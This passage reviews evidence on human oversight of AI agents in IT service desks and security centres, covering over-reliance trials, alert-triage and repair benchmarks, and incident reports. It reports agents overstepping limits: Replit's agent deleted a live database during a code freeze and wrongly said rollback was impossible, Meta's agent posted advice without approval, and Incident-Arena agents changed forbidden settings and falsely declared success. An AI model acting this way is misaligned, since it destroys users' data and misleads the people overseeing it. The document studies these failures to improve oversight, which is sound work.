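Trials with IT staff have mostly measured speed and accuracy. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025) gave four tasks in a simulated company to 162 freelance administrators who manage employees' access to computer systems. Those with an AI agent's suggestions scored 2.66 out of 4 on average, compared with 1.80 for those without, and needed 43% less time to reach the same accuracy. An earlier Microsoft trial, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024), found that administrators using Copilot were 34.5% more accurate and took 29.8% less time.

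These participants are the closest to a provider's own staff, but Bono and colleagues did not measure over-reliance or report how well the agent did alone, so it is unclear whether the administrators checked its suggestions or simply copied them.

Two small studies followed engineers at work, but neither measured how many AI errors reviewers missed. In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026), an AI helped an on-call team improve its runbooks, the written procedures for handling faults. Over 17 weeks the team created 28 changes and accepted most of the AI's suggestions, but a reviewer rejected one that told engineers to check a log file that did not exist. *ARGUS* (2026) reports that six on-call engineers verify each command from an AI diagnosis tool before they run it. The tool came from their own company, which the paper warns may have made their comments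 more positive.

### Fourteen months in a university security centre

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a much fuller account of AI in daily ticket work. Two researchers joined as junior analysts in a large university's security operations centre, the team that watches its network for attacks. Over 14 months they learned the job and built an AI assistant for it.

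Much of the analysts' work was copying and pasting. For each alert, an analyst searched the logs for the affected computer, looked up its owner and checked outside addresses against services that list malicious ones. The assistant, a language-model agent running on the centre's own hardware, did these searches and drafted a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It could only read data, not close tickets or disable accounts, so analysts made every decision and signed the final reports.

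In the last four months, experienced analysts could choose whether to use the assistant, and in the first four weeks they used it on only three tickets. It presented its findings as text, and one analyst insisted on repeating the searches by hand. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages that each search returned. A separate tool captured them, so the language model could not make them up. In the last four weeks, analysts used the assistant on about 48% of the centre's tickets.

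The researchers then compared the drafts with the final reports on 108 tickets from six analysts:

| What the analyst kept | Tickets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Some or all of the text | 98 | 91% |
| The verdict | 72 | 67% |
| The recommendation | 74 | 69% |

The first row is the paper's headline figure of more than 90% reuse, which includes 63 reports that kept only part of the draft. Analysts removed the recommended action from 34 tickets and never added one. When they changed a verdict, they made it less serious 34 times and more serious twice. The assistant judged 38 tickets benign, and the paper's counts imply that analysts closed all of them as benign.

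Analysts closed 26 "uncertain" tickets as benign, and many of these decisions were probably right, because 15 of the tickets concerned a tunnelling service that is ordinary on a network where students run their own devices. Analysts also filled in missing details on 12 tickets, and one analyst caught an invented web address by asking where it had come from.

But the study didn't measure how often tickets were wrongly closed. If the assistant called an attack benign and the analyst agreed, the study would record a reused draft and a matching verdict. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts weren't independent judges of the assistant's accuracy, because it had influenced them, and suggest paying other analysts to redo some tickets. The screenshots don't solve this problem, because they prove that a lookup service gave a certain answer but not that the assistant searched the right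 logs.

The estimated time saving of 30% to 50% is uncertain too. Software timed the tickets analysts handled with the assistant, but the analysts estimated from memory how long manual ones took. With the assistant, two analysts had median times of 9.9 and 7.6 minutes, against manual estimates of 10 to 20 minutes and about 15. A third analyst's median was 20.6 minutes, against estimates of 8 for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. The timer kept running during interruptions, which understates the saving, but analysts may have chosen easy tickets for the assistant, which would overstate it.

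The centre resembles a service desk, with its ticket queue and part-time student staff. The main difference is that an intruder will not complain when staff wrongly close a ticket, as a service desk user may.

### Why approval rates and times don't reveal rubber-stamping

A provider can't reliably identify careless reviewers from their approval rates alone. Suppose 50 of 1,000 AI proposals are wrong. A careful reviewer who rejects 35 of the wrong ones and approves everything else has an approval rate of 96.5%. So does a careless reviewer who rejects 35 proposals at random, of which only about two are wrong.

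Review time is also a poor measure of how well reviewers catch errors. An experienced agent can confirm a password-reset ticket in seconds, while a distracted one may leave a ticket open over lunch. In the phishing trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts took about 51 minutes to finish the queue and the control group took about 57, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet one group missed the planted phishing email far more often than the other.

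To detect rubber-stamping, the provider needs to know what share of wrong proposals each reviewer rejects. It also needs to know what share of correct proposals they reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

### Remedies

Asking reviewers for their own answer before they see the AI's is a well-known remedy for over-reliance, and *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which it helped. It doesn't fully protect against over-reliance, because the 17 physicians' answers that changed from right to wrong had all been recorded before the AI's appeared. Chanda and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so they can't show how much the order helped.

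Other prompts that make people stop and think may have similar effects. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several on people who were writing with AI. Only one pair of techniques differed significantly in over-reliance, and the effect was small. Judging before seeing the AI's output also takes about as long as triage without AI, so it is practical for a service desk only in audits and a few high-impact decisions.

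Evidence that reviewers can check quickly is more practical, but it can mislead them. When the physicians were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the AI's sources seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. Convincing sources were not randomly assigned to answers, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone, but can increase it otherwise.

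Showing reviewers the AI's evidence before its judgement may help them catch errors. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw a wrong AI judgement with its evidence and reasoning had roughly half the odds of choosing the correct label of raters who worked alone. When the screen left out the judgement, the drop was smaller and not statistically significant. As in the blind audit, a ticketing screen could hide the AI's priority until the reviewer clicks to see it.

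Planting wrong proposals in the review queue would test reviewers in the same way that known urgent tickets test auditors. The phishing trial shows that planted errors work as a measurement. Telling reviewers afterwards what they missed might also help them improve, but the trial did not test this. The provider needs to plant many errors, because if reviewers catch 14 out of 20, the true share could be anywhere from 46% to 88%. The software has to cancel each planted proposal whatever the reviewer decides, or a missed one will affect a real customer.

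The evidence for limits on workload is indirect. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, experts working without a countdown gave their own first estimate a weight of 0.57 and the AI's 0.41. With a countdown, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer AI errors when a correction took extra effort. Neither experiment tested a cap on tickets per hour. A simple first step is to make disagreeing as easy as agreeing, because busy staff will approve the AI's priority if approving takes one click and changing it takes a form and a written reason.

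Two reviewers catch fewer errors than they would if they worked independently and their misses were unrelated, because they tend to miss the same tickets. If each reviewer catches 54% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 79%. But if half of the errors are obvious and each reviewer catches 90% of those, while the other half are subtle and each catches 18%, each reviewer still catches 54% overall, but together they catch only 66%. The second reviewer should also work without seeing the first one's decision, because seeing it creates the same pressure to agree.

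### When review improves the result

Chanda and colleagues' physicians became more accurate with the AI, rising from 70.8% to 82.6%. This sounds like an argument for combining the two. But the paper's counts imply that the AI alone was right in 87.5% of cases:

| Physician's final answer | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 577 | 31 | 608 |
| Wrong | 67 | 61 | 128 |
| Total | 644 | 92 | 736 |

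As reviewers, the physicians caught 31 of the AI's 92 errors (34%) but gave a wrong answer in 67 cases where the AI was right. Accepting every AI answer would have produced 36 more correct answers. Exam-style questions favour the AI, however, because they contain all the available information about the patient.

Confidence thresholds may make errors harder to catch by sending reviewers the hardest cases. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people working alone correctly answered only 19% of the low-confidence questions that the AI had got wrong. If the same holds for tickets, assuming d = 0.7 for a provider's review queue is far too optimistic.

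Human reviewers catch obvious AI errors more reliably than subtle ones. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested US military cadets at West Point and members of the public on identification tasks with AI advice. On easy tasks, the cadets followed wrong advice an estimated 8% of the time and the public 18%.

Reviewers are also useful when they have information the AI lacks. The university analysts knew what students normally do on the network. A service desk agent may know that a customer's payroll runs tonight, and can ask the user whether colleagues have the same problem.

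Even weak review can be worthwhile before an expensive or irreversible action. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, a two-minute check that catches 34% of errors saves time overall when an error wastes more than about five hours of work, provided reviewers rarely reject correct proposals. Restarting the wrong production server could easily waste that much, while putting a ticket in the wrong category seldom would.

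A provider could test how well its staff catch AI errors by taking 200 of its own tickets with known answers and comparing the results of the AI alone, staff alone, and staff who can see the AI's proposals. If staff with the AI do no better than the AI alone on some category of ticket, they would do more good checking audit samples than approving those tickets one by one.

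## Benchmark tests of AI agents that investigate and close alerts

A provider that lets an agent close alerts without review needs to know how often the agent closes an alert about a real problem. A benchmark, a fixed set of cases with known answers, can measure this. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark for security alerts. Each test starts with a single alert. The agent decides what to search for in the logs and when it has seen enough to close the alert or escalate it to an analyst.

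The researchers took a public four-day recording of activity on a company network, which included a staged attack, and replayed it through monitoring software. Their sample contains 1,247 of the resulting alerts, of which 225 were caused by the attack and 1,022 were harmless.

### Five common agent designs

The researchers tested five ways of organising an agent. All used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and the same search tools.

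| Design | How it decides | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then answers | 91 (40.4%) |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each after seeing the last result | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three separate ReAct investigations and takes the majority answer | 122 (54.2%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision | 115 (51.1%) |
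| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers questions to check its decision | 158 (70.2%) |

The simplest design missed the fewest attack alerts and, judging by its scores, produced only about one false positive. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert as the simplest design and did worst. The figures for ReAct and Self-Refine were derived from the paper's totals.

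An agent can miss 40% of the attack alerts without missing 40% of the attacks, because one attack can set off many alerts. Most of the attack alerts came from two activities, guessing folder names on a web server and scanning a WordPress site for weaknesses. Direct-Prompt escalated 86 of the 126 alerts from the first and 47 of the 94 from the second, so an analyst would have heard about both. But if an attack sets off only one alert, an agent that fails to escalate that alert misses the whole attack.

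The five designs often missed different attack alerts. A provider that ran all five and escalated an alert whenever any of them did would catch 199 of the 225 attack alerts, missing 11.6%, but would also send people 143 harmless ones.

### Why the agents closed real attacks

The first cause was that agents treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Across the five designs, agents found no records for 211 of the 602 attack alerts they missed.

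The agents' habit of closing alerts after finding nothing is hard to notice because these closures are usually correct. The agents closed 937 harmless alerts this way and missed 211 attacks, so about 82% of the closures were correct. But 82% of all the alerts in the sample were harmless, so an alert closed after an agent found nothing was about as likely to be an attack as one picked at random. Some attack alerts may also be hard to investigate for other reasons, so the empty searches may not have caused all 211 misses.

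Self-review also introduced more errors than it fixed. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions and made 79 right ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 right ones wrong, which cut the number of attack alerts the agent caught from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the agent had retrieved no new records, so it was mostly reinterpreting evidence it already had. Fault reports from Nokia's ASTRA also became less accurate over five rounds of AI review.

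All the agents except Direct-Prompt averaged fewer successful searches before closing an alert than before escalating it, although people may never look at a closed alert again. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 before closing and 1.24 before escalating.

### How AIDA works

The researchers designed a system called AIDA to address these three problems. It splits the work between three language-model agents and an ordinary program, which share a record that they can add to but not change:

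1. The Strategist decides what to search for, up to five times per round. The program, called the Executor, runs each search and records whether it found something, found nothing or failed.
2. The Strategist commits to a decision and cites the evidence for it.
3. The Adversary sees the decision and the evidence, but not the Strategist's private reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the decision and for missing evidence that could change it.
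4. The Judge weighs both sides. To escalate, it needs concrete evidence of an attack. To close, it needs a harmless explanation, or a search thorough enough to justify closing without one. It can also order another round, up to a limit of three.

In one case, a user had logged in to her email seven times in three minutes. The Strategist classified this as an attack with a confidence of 0.95. The Adversary pointed out that there were no failed logins and no connections from outside the company, and that an email program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert. A confidence threshold of 0.9 would have accepted the Strategist's wrong classification.

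On the full sample, AIDA missed seven attack alerts (3.1%) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people. It took about 13 seconds and cost 11 cents per alert.

### How far the result carries

The sample was easier than these figures suggest. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and, according to the paper's table, no harmless ones. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false positives, beating AIDA on both counts. Nobody could have known this in advance, and on a busy public website the same rules would also fire for broken links. But the test can't show whether AIDA is good at investigating or just tends to escalate web-server errors.

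AIDA did worst on the rare attack types. It missed all three alerts from a scan for open services and one of the two alerts in which the attacker gained administrator rights. Five alerts are too few for a reliable error rate, but an attacker with administrator rights is more dangerous than one guessing folder names.

It is also unclear how much the debate between agents helped. The researchers removed parts of AIDA and tested the remainder on 300 of the alerts. The published scores correspond to these counts:

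| Agents used | Attack alerts missed (of 54) | False positives (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone missed as few attack alerts as the full system and cost less than a fifth as much. In the full test, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times. Every reversal removed a false alarm, so the Judge caught no attacks that the Strategist had missed.

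The reduction in missed attacks therefore probably came mostly from how the Strategist works. Its instructions state that a missed attack is far worse than a false alarm, and that finding no related events doesn't make an alert harmless. The researchers adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording, which may also have helped. A provider can cheaply add similar warnings to its own agent and test them before paying for a debate.

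AIDA's precision also depends on the share of alerts that are real attacks. AIDA escalated 18.4% of the 1,247 alerts, or about 230, and 218 of those were attacks. This is consistent with the paper's reported precision of 94.8% and implies about 12 false positives. But 18% of the alerts in this sample were real, far more than most security teams see. If only 1% were real, the same error rates would give a precision of about 45%. Out of 10,000 alerts, AIDA would escalate 97 real ones and 116 harmless ones.

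Tsegai and colleagues also tested AIDA on a second recording from the same collection, in which 20 of 337 alerts were attacks. It caught 19 of them, with two false positives. This is encouraging, but with so few attacks the true recall could be as low as 75%. In the missed case, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in a long scan. The search returned only the original alert, and all three agents agreed to close it.

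Results also depended heavily on the model. In the 300-alert test, the small open model Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1, but Llama 3.1 8B, given the same instructions, caught only five of the 54 attack alerts.

### The six-alert study

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, from January 2026, is much more optimistic. It concludes from the six synthetic alerts described earlier that triage with a language model can reduce missed detections without lowering precision. The agent, which used a small Mistral model, caught one more attack than the fixed rules did.

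The agent caught all four attacks, but its true recall could be as low as 47%, well below Direct-Prompt's 60%. The test also supplied the background information with each alert, so an empty search could not mislead the agent. The survey presents its prototypes as minimal demonstrations, and the result shows only that such an agent can run.

### Diagnosing IT faults

Most benchmarks for IT operations start with a known fault and ask the agent to find its cause. *ITBench* (Jha and colleagues, 2025) reported that agents with leading models resolved only 11.4% of scenarios about keeping services running. In May 2026, Artificial Analysis and IBM launched *ITBench-AA*, which uses 59 tasks based on *ITBench*. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46%. On a later Artificial Analysis leaderboard, GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 56.2%, ahead of Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash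 with 52.5%.

The 2025 and 2026 scores are not directly comparable, because the newer test requires only a diagnosis and is scored differently. An agent that misses any true cause scores zero; otherwise, its score is the share of its answers that are right. For example, if a fault has two causes, an agent that names both plus a component that didn't contribute scores 67%. Every task contains a fault, so the test can't measure how often an agent would report one in a healthy system.

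OpenRCA, a set of 335 recorded faults, has the same limitation. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined cases from OpenRCA, ITBench and other collections into a test of 90 faults. It compared specialised diagnostic agents with simple set-ups that let the model decide how to use the data. With three mid-priced models (GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5), the simple set-ups named a true cause first in 65% to 77% of cases on average, against 16% to 53% for the specialised agents.

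*Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) found a similar gap, with three general-purpose agents at 78% to 80% accuracy and OpenRCA's own agent at 47%. According to Bi and colleagues, fixed procedures can skip the decisive evidence. For example, an agent never reads the logs if its procedure has no step for doing so.

AIDA also imposes a procedure, but only on how the system reaches a decision. The Strategist is free to choose its searches. A provider could likewise let its agent investigate freely but set strict rules for closing alerts.

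Bi and colleagues' accuracy figures are probably higher than a provider would see. They screened 542 cases and excluded 56 because neither an AI judge nor an automatic check could find evidence of the fault in the data. They had good reason to exclude these, but such faults also occur at real service desks, where an agent may wrongly close them.

### Repairing live systems

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could repair faults in running applications. After the agent declares it has finished, software sends fresh traffic for three minutes and measures errors and delays. The software also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the agent changed only what it was allowed to change. The agent has to pass every check.

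The study ran 3,000 trials on 20 tasks in October 2026. GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of its trials on average, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 44%. The best configuration passed 64.3%. Thirteen of the tasks used the same chat application, so the ranking might differ on other systems.

In 448 trials, about 15% of the total, the agent failed after changing a setting that was off limits. In 756 trials, it declared success while the service was still too slow or producing too many errors. Of the trials in which agents carried out every step of the correct repair, 41% still failed. Some agents stopped before a backlog had cleared, and others kept making changes. In 38 trials, the agent fixed a limit on database connections and then raised it past the safe maximum.

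A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a safe repair. Fu and colleagues cite a test in which 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still led to an invalid recovery action. In another, human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

Many benchmarks would not detect these problems. AIOpsLab, a set of 48 tasks from 2025, passes a repair if every service is running afterwards, without checking for side effects. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InfraBench*, also conclude that immediate recovery is an incomplete measure. The table, which draws partly on Fu and colleagues' comparison, shows what the main benchmarks score:

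| Benchmark | Missed problems | False alarms in healthy systems | Harmful changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT-BENCH | Yes | Yes, on harmless alerts | No, the agent can only read |
| ITBench-AA | Yes, missed causes | No | No, the agent works on recorded data |
| OpenRCA | Yes, missed causes | No | No, the agent works on recorded data |
| AIOpsLab | Yes | Partly | No |
| ORCA-bench | Yes | Yes, 195 of 1,079 tasks have no fault | No, the agent works on recorded data |
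| Incident-Arena | Yes, unrepaired faults | No | Yes |

None of the six benchmarks scores all three. An agent could do well on Incident-Arena and still restart healthy servers at a real company, because Incident-Arena has no cases where the right answer is to leave the system alone.

Benchmarks cover tickets less than alerts and outages. EnterpriseOps-Gym, which *StarHarness* (2026) describes, is the closest to service desk work. It has 103 workflows in ServiceNow, including incident and change tasks, and checks the records the agent leaves behind. These checks can show whether an agent updates a ticket correctly, but a test of triage would also need urgent tickets that look routine.

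### Which security lessons apply to IT faults

The warning about empty searches applies directly here. An agent that searches for payment errors under a server's old name will find none. An IT fault can also stop a server from writing logs, so missing entries may be a symptom of the fault. Before counting an empty result as evidence, the software could repeat the search for something that should be there, such as the server's routine requests in the same minutes. If that search also finds nothing, the alert should go to a person.

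As in security, longer investigations do not reliably improve agents' results in IT. On ITBench-AA, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 steps per task and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 steps and scored 30%. In Incident-Arena, raising the models' reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest improved the pass rate by less than five points and more than doubled the cost. A provider would probably gain more by specifying what evidence the agent needs before it can close an alert.

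The evidence required to close an alert, like the review threshold, should depend on how much harm an error could do. AIDA instead treats every missed attack as serious. A provider can require a harmless explanation for every payment alert it closes and accept weaker evidence for alerts from a test machine.

IT teams also have an advantage over security teams because most faults, unlike attacks, aren't deliberately hidden. After a repair to the payment server, monitoring software can keep the alert open until the error rate has returned to normal and stayed there for ten minutes. This would catch many of the repairs that Incident-Arena's agents declared finished too early, though it wouldn't help with faults that no monitor measures.

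A provider can run a similar test on its own old alerts before letting an agent close new ones. It should give the agent read-only access, keep the usual share of harmless alerts and have people independently check the correct answers. It should also count missed incidents separately from missed alerts, because one outage can produce hundreds of alerts while another produces only one.

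## Incident reports and recovery when the AI is confidently wrong

Benchmarks test agents on prepared faults, while incident reports describe what happened when an AI made a mistake on a live system, and sometimes who could have stopped it. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 have both press coverage and statements from the companies involved, though the companies and their critics disagree about some of the causes.

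### Replit: a deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was testing Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs software. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It did this during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system, and despite instructions not to proceed without human approval.

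These restrictions didn't stop the agent because it could still reach the live database while doing development work. Replit was in the best position to prevent this, by keeping the development and production environments apart. After the deletion, it began separating their databases automatically, which its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said would prevent such deletions "categorically", according to Tom's Hardware. Replit also improved its rollback tools and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

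The agent told Lemkin about the deletion and said that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually. Javaji and colleagues warn that a confident report nobody can verify is often worse than no report, and Lemkin could have lost his data by believing this one. Staff should check the backups themselves before accepting an agent's claim that data is lost. They should be just as careful with its explanation of the cause. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", but a language model can produce a plausible explanation on request, whether or not it is true.

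### AWS: a disputed outage

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending, went down in one region. The Financial Times later reported that the outage lasted 13 hours and that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the newspaper's sources said Kiro had decided to "delete and re-create the environment".

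Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. Its statement doesn't address whether Kiro deleted the environment.

The two accounts still agree that the permissions were too broad. In a copy of the Financial Times article on Hacker News, employees say that AI tools had the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers didn't need the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and later made peer review mandatory for production access. A second engineer could therefore have stopped the change, whether or not the AI was to blame. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but users can configure what it may do, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*.

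Accounts also differ on a second incident, involving another Amazon AI tool. The Decoder quotes a senior AWS employee who called the outages small but "entirely foreseeable". Amazon denies that a second event affected AWS.

Neither side explains how staff noticed the December outage, but Amazon says no customers contacted it about the interruption. If the service really was down for 13 hours, a provider that relied on complaints would have missed the outage. Many customers probably look at their spending only now and then.

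### Meta: wrong advice on an internal forum

A case that became public in March 2026 is closer to service desk work. An engineer at Meta used an in-house AI agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The Information reported that the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval.

The colleague followed the advice, which was wrong. For almost two hours, engineers had access to company and user data that they weren't authorised to see, according to Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026). The mistake triggered a security alert that Meta rated at the second-highest severity on its internal scale. An employee said other security issues had made the incident worse. Meta said nobody had mishandled user data, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent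 caused a serious security incident at Meta*.

The engineer who started the agent could have caught the mistake if the tool had required approval before posting. Approval settings can easily leave out messages, because posting one doesn't change any infrastructure. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, for example, can post to Teams without approval even in Review mode.

The colleague could also have tested the advice first, as Meta's spokesperson emphasised in comments to The Verge that Slashdot quotes. The spokesperson added that a footer identified the reply as a bot's. That label is weak protection, since many analysts in Bono's phishing trial accepted a wrong verdict even though they knew it came from an AI. In the quoted comments, the spokesperson mentions no change to the agent or to Meta's procedures.

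### Why triage failures rarely become public

None of these is a pure triage failure, in which an AI only misrouted, downgraded or closed a ticket. Public reports of such failures may exist but are probably rare.

People notice a deleted database, but a faulty triage model may delay hundreds of tickets by a day or two each without any single delay being newsworthy. If one of those tickets was an early warning of an outage, the postmortem will probably list the technical fault as the cause and the wrong priority only as a reason for the slow response. The EU's reporting rules also depend on an incident's effects, such as how long a service was down, so a wrong priority that causes no serious disruption doesn't need a report.

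Public collections of AI failures have the same gap. The AI Incident Database entry on the AWS outage gathers press articles and Amazon's reply, but a misrouted ticket is unlikely to produce either. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera looked for cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. According to RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news report, Cyera examined 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, of which 344 concerned companies. It found actual damage in 137 cases, including 65 in which an agent deleted data. Deletions are much easier to notice than wrong priorities, so these figures can't show which error is more common.

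Cyera, which sells security software for AI agents, estimates that requiring a person to confirm irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 cases. The estimate seems to assume that the person would have rejected those actions.

### A disbanded team at 0.97 confidence

The hypothetical provider leaves 9,000 tickets a month unreviewed, or about 300 a day. Suppose it disbands its remote-access team and divides the work between the network and accounts teams, but nobody updates the triage model. Every day the model sends 12 of these tickets to the old team's queue with a confidence score of 0.97, high enough to skip review.

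Most of the usual signs of misrouting are missing here. The receiving team would normally pass a misrouted ticket on, but this team has no members. The tickets are still open, so no one can reopen them. If the provider measures accuracy on closed tickets, as Softtech does, it never counts these 12 as errors.

An audit sample will find the problem eventually. Suppose staff check ten randomly chosen unreviewed tickets a day, or 300 a month. Since 4% of the tickets go to the old team, the chance of meeting at least one within a given number of days is

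1 − 0.96^(10 × days)

This is 34% after one day, 71% after three and 94% after seven. By the end of the seventh day, 84 tickets are in the queue.

Those figures assume that the auditor recognises the error, which is easy to miss because "remote access" looks like a sensible place for a remote-access ticket. If auditors notice only 70% of these errors, the chance of finding one falls to 57% within three days and 86% within seven. Auditors need an up-to-date list of teams and should immediately report any ticket sent to a team that no longer exists, because more will follow, whereas ordinary misrouted tickets may be one-offs.

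An alarm on untouched tickets works much faster. Suppose the 12 tickets arrive 40 minutes apart, starting at nine in the morning, and the alarm goes off when any ticket has gone unopened for four hours. It goes off at one o'clock, when seven tickets are waiting. A rule that stops the software from sending tickets to a queue with no active members would catch the first ticket. The provider should have both, because the alarm also works when a team exists but is neglecting its queue.

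### Recovery in eight steps

Suppose the provider has no such alarm and an auditor finds the problem at the end of the seventh day. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) covers limiting an agent's autonomy, containing failures and recovering from mistakes. For a triage model, a sensible order is:

1. Switch the affected category to suggestions only.
2. Find every decision that may contain the same error, by model version, category and time.
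3. Re-triage those tickets, starting with the ones that could do the most harm.
4. Reverse the wrong actions.
5. Tell the affected users and customers.
6. Find the cause.
7. Add the cases to the tests.
8. Restore autonomy in stages, against criteria set in advance.

This order is a judgement call, and some steps will overlap. But the switch should come first, because finding the cause may take days and the model will keep making the same mistake until then.

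The provider should define the affected category by what the tickets are about, not by where the model sent them. If it only blocks the queue the model was using, the model may send the same tickets to its second-ranked queue, which could be just as wrong. People need to triage 12 tickets a day in this category, which takes 24 minutes at two minutes each. Switching off the whole model would send them another 288 tickets a day, so the software should have a separate switch for each category. If staff can't tell which categories are affected, they should switch off the model for all of them until they can.

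### Finding and re-triaging the tickets

The model made about 2,100 unreviewed decisions in those seven days. Staff can find the 84 obvious errors by searching the old queue, but the reorganisation may have changed other teams' work too. If staff check 150 of the other 2,016 decisions at random and find no errors, up to 2% of the 2,016, or about 40 tickets, could still be wrong. They should also look for tickets that the software merged into one of the 84 as duplicates, because those users are waiting too.

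This search is possible only if the software recorded which model version made each decision. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that keep a memory between tasks, finds that most systems don't record which actions depended on which information. When a piece of information turns out to be wrong, there is no definite list of decisions to repair.

Triaging the 84 tickets properly takes 5.6 hours at four minutes each, so the order matters. One person can skim all of them in about 42 minutes, at 30 seconds each, and pull out any that involve a critical service or a user who can't work. The AI's priorities are a poor guide to the order because they may also be wrong. Age is also a poor guide, since a seven-day-old request for a mouse can wait longer than a payment fault from this morning.

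### Reversing the errors and telling people

Staff then move each ticket to the right team and correct its priority. They should keep the original opening time, because counting the deadline from the day of the transfer would make late tickets look on time.

Each user needs a short message explaining the delay and asking whether the problem still exists. Some will have found a workaround or given up, and others will have opened a second ticket. The provider should also tell each customer how many of its tickets were delayed, for how long and whether any concerned a critical service. If one of the tickets might describe a reportable incident at a bank, the bank needs to hear about it immediately, even if the provider doesn't yet know the cause, because the legal deadlines can run out long before the investigation ends.

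### Finding the cause and testing the repair

The provider should find out why the model made the error and why nothing caught it. The model chose the old team because it had learned from old tickets, and the people who planned the reorganisation didn't think to update it. The error lasted a week because the old team's queue still accepted tickets and nobody was watching it. If the provider fixes only the model, the same kind of error could go unnoticed again after the next reorganisation.

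*Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (Erman, Francini and Papadis, 2026) describes similar failures in automated networks, where a service looks healthy although the system has acted on outdated information or made only part of a change. The paper proposes a profile for each service that states what the system must check, record, recover and audit. For ticket routing, such a profile could require the system to check that every destination is staffed.

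Retraining on recent tickets won't fix the model quickly. At 12 tickets a day, a year of training data contains about 4,400 labeled with the old team's name. Two teams now share the work, so staff can't correct the labels with search and replace. Until the labels are right, a rule that sends remote-access tickets to a person is safer than a retrained model.

As with audit samples, the provider needs separate tickets for fixing the model and for testing the fix. It could use half of the 84 to correct the model and keep the other half as a permanent test. It should also plant a test ticket for each new team after every change to the organisation.

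### Restoring autonomy in stages

Someone outside the team that runs the AI should write the criteria for each stage before anyone sees the new results, or there will be pressure to accept whatever the model achieves. These figures are a starting point for a category with 12 tickets a day:

| Stage | What the AI may do | Move to the next stage when |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suggest a team, while a person decides | At most 3 errors in 60 tickets, about five days |
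| 2 | Route alone during staffed hours, with a check of every ticket the same day | At most 3 errors in another 60 tickets, and none untouched for four hours |
| 3 | Route alone at all times, with a check of three tickets a day | At most 5 errors in 90 checks, about a month |
| 4 | Route alone, with the normal audit sample | |

A single ticket sent to a team that no longer exists should return the category to stage 1, whatever the total.

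A model that routes 97% of these tickets correctly has an 89% chance of passing stage 1, while one that routes 85% correctly has about a 1.5% chance. Demanding 60 correct answers in a row would be a mistake, because the 97% model would pass only 16% of the time.

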